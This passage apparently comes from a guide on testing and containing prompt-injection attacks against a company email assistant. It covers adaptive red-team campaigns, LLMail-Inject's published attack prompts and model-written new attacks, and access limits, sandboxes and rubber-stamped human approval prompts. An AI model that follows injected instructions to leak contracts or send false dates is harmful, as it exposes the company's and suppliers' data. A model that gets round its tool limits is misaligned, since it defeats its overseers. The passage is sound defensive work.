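Adaptive tests cost more than replaying a list, particularly when they involve skilled people, but the two should be compared by the cost of getting the same evidence, not the cost per attempt. Kaur considers a campaign that would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. If fixed prompts succeed once in 1,000 attempts against a weak system and once in 2,000 against a strong one, about 4,400 would have to fail to provide the same evidence. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur warns against counting an expert's hundred linked attempts as a hundred trials, since they amount to one campaign. The calculation also assumes that the attackers can break weak systems. The baseline test gives some indication of whether they can. If they can't break the assistant with the guardrail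 off, their failure with it on is very little evidence that the guardrail works.

A small company may still be unable to afford human testers. It could run the static and automated stages, ask the vendor for the rest, and spend the savings on limiting what the assistant can do. That would probably be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for an employee to send.

Most attackers don't have 500 attempts and full documentation, which is a good reason to report each stage separately. The later stages still belong in the test because a determined attacker can buy the product and practise. An adaptive test can also distinguish better products from worse ones, because informed attackers don't always succeed, as the second phase of LLMail-Inject showed.

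The worry about spreading attack knowledge is better founded. Abdelnabi and colleagues published more than 200,000 attack prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers can use them too. They also had a language model write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques found in the successful prompts. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Public attacks help people write new ones, though less so against better models. They also help defenders, because vendors can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

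A company testing its own assistant can mostly avoid this problem. It can restrict access to the attack text, send the vendor the attacks that worked, and publish only the method and the counts. Secrecy also helps the company, because attacks that end up in a vendor's training data are much less useful for a retest.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

No test result rules out a bypass, so the company also has to consider what happens after one. *R-BED* distinguishes the chance of a failure from the harm it causes, and containment reduces the harm. Suppose 2% of attacks get past the guardrail and the document store holds 5,000 contracts. If the assistant can open only the ten contracts of the supplier named in the user's request, 2% of attacks still get through, but each one exposes at most ten contracts. The table adds one limit at a time.

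| Limit added | What a successful attack could still do |
|---|---|
| None | Send any contract to anyone |
| Open only the named supplier's contracts | Send those contracts to anyone |
| Email only approved addresses | Send them to the wrong approved address, or send false dates |
| Copy delivery dates from a database with ordinary code | Mislead the reader in the rest of the message |

Each limit makes the assistant less useful. It can no longer compare suppliers, write to a new contact or handle a date that exists only in a contract. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) similarly describes sandboxes, which isolate an assistant from the rest of a computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Willison nevertheless agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that may attract attackers. Both also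 recommend restricting the agent's network access and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach.

Asking a person to approve every email is a weak limit because people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real users might be somewhat more careful. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions. The email assistant could ask for approval only before writing to a new address.

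The company should test these limits without the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending forbidden tool calls directly to the system that is supposed to block them. For example, a tester might tell the mail gateway to email a contract to an unapproved address. If the gateway sends it, the limit exists only in the assistant's instructions, and a prompt injection could override it.
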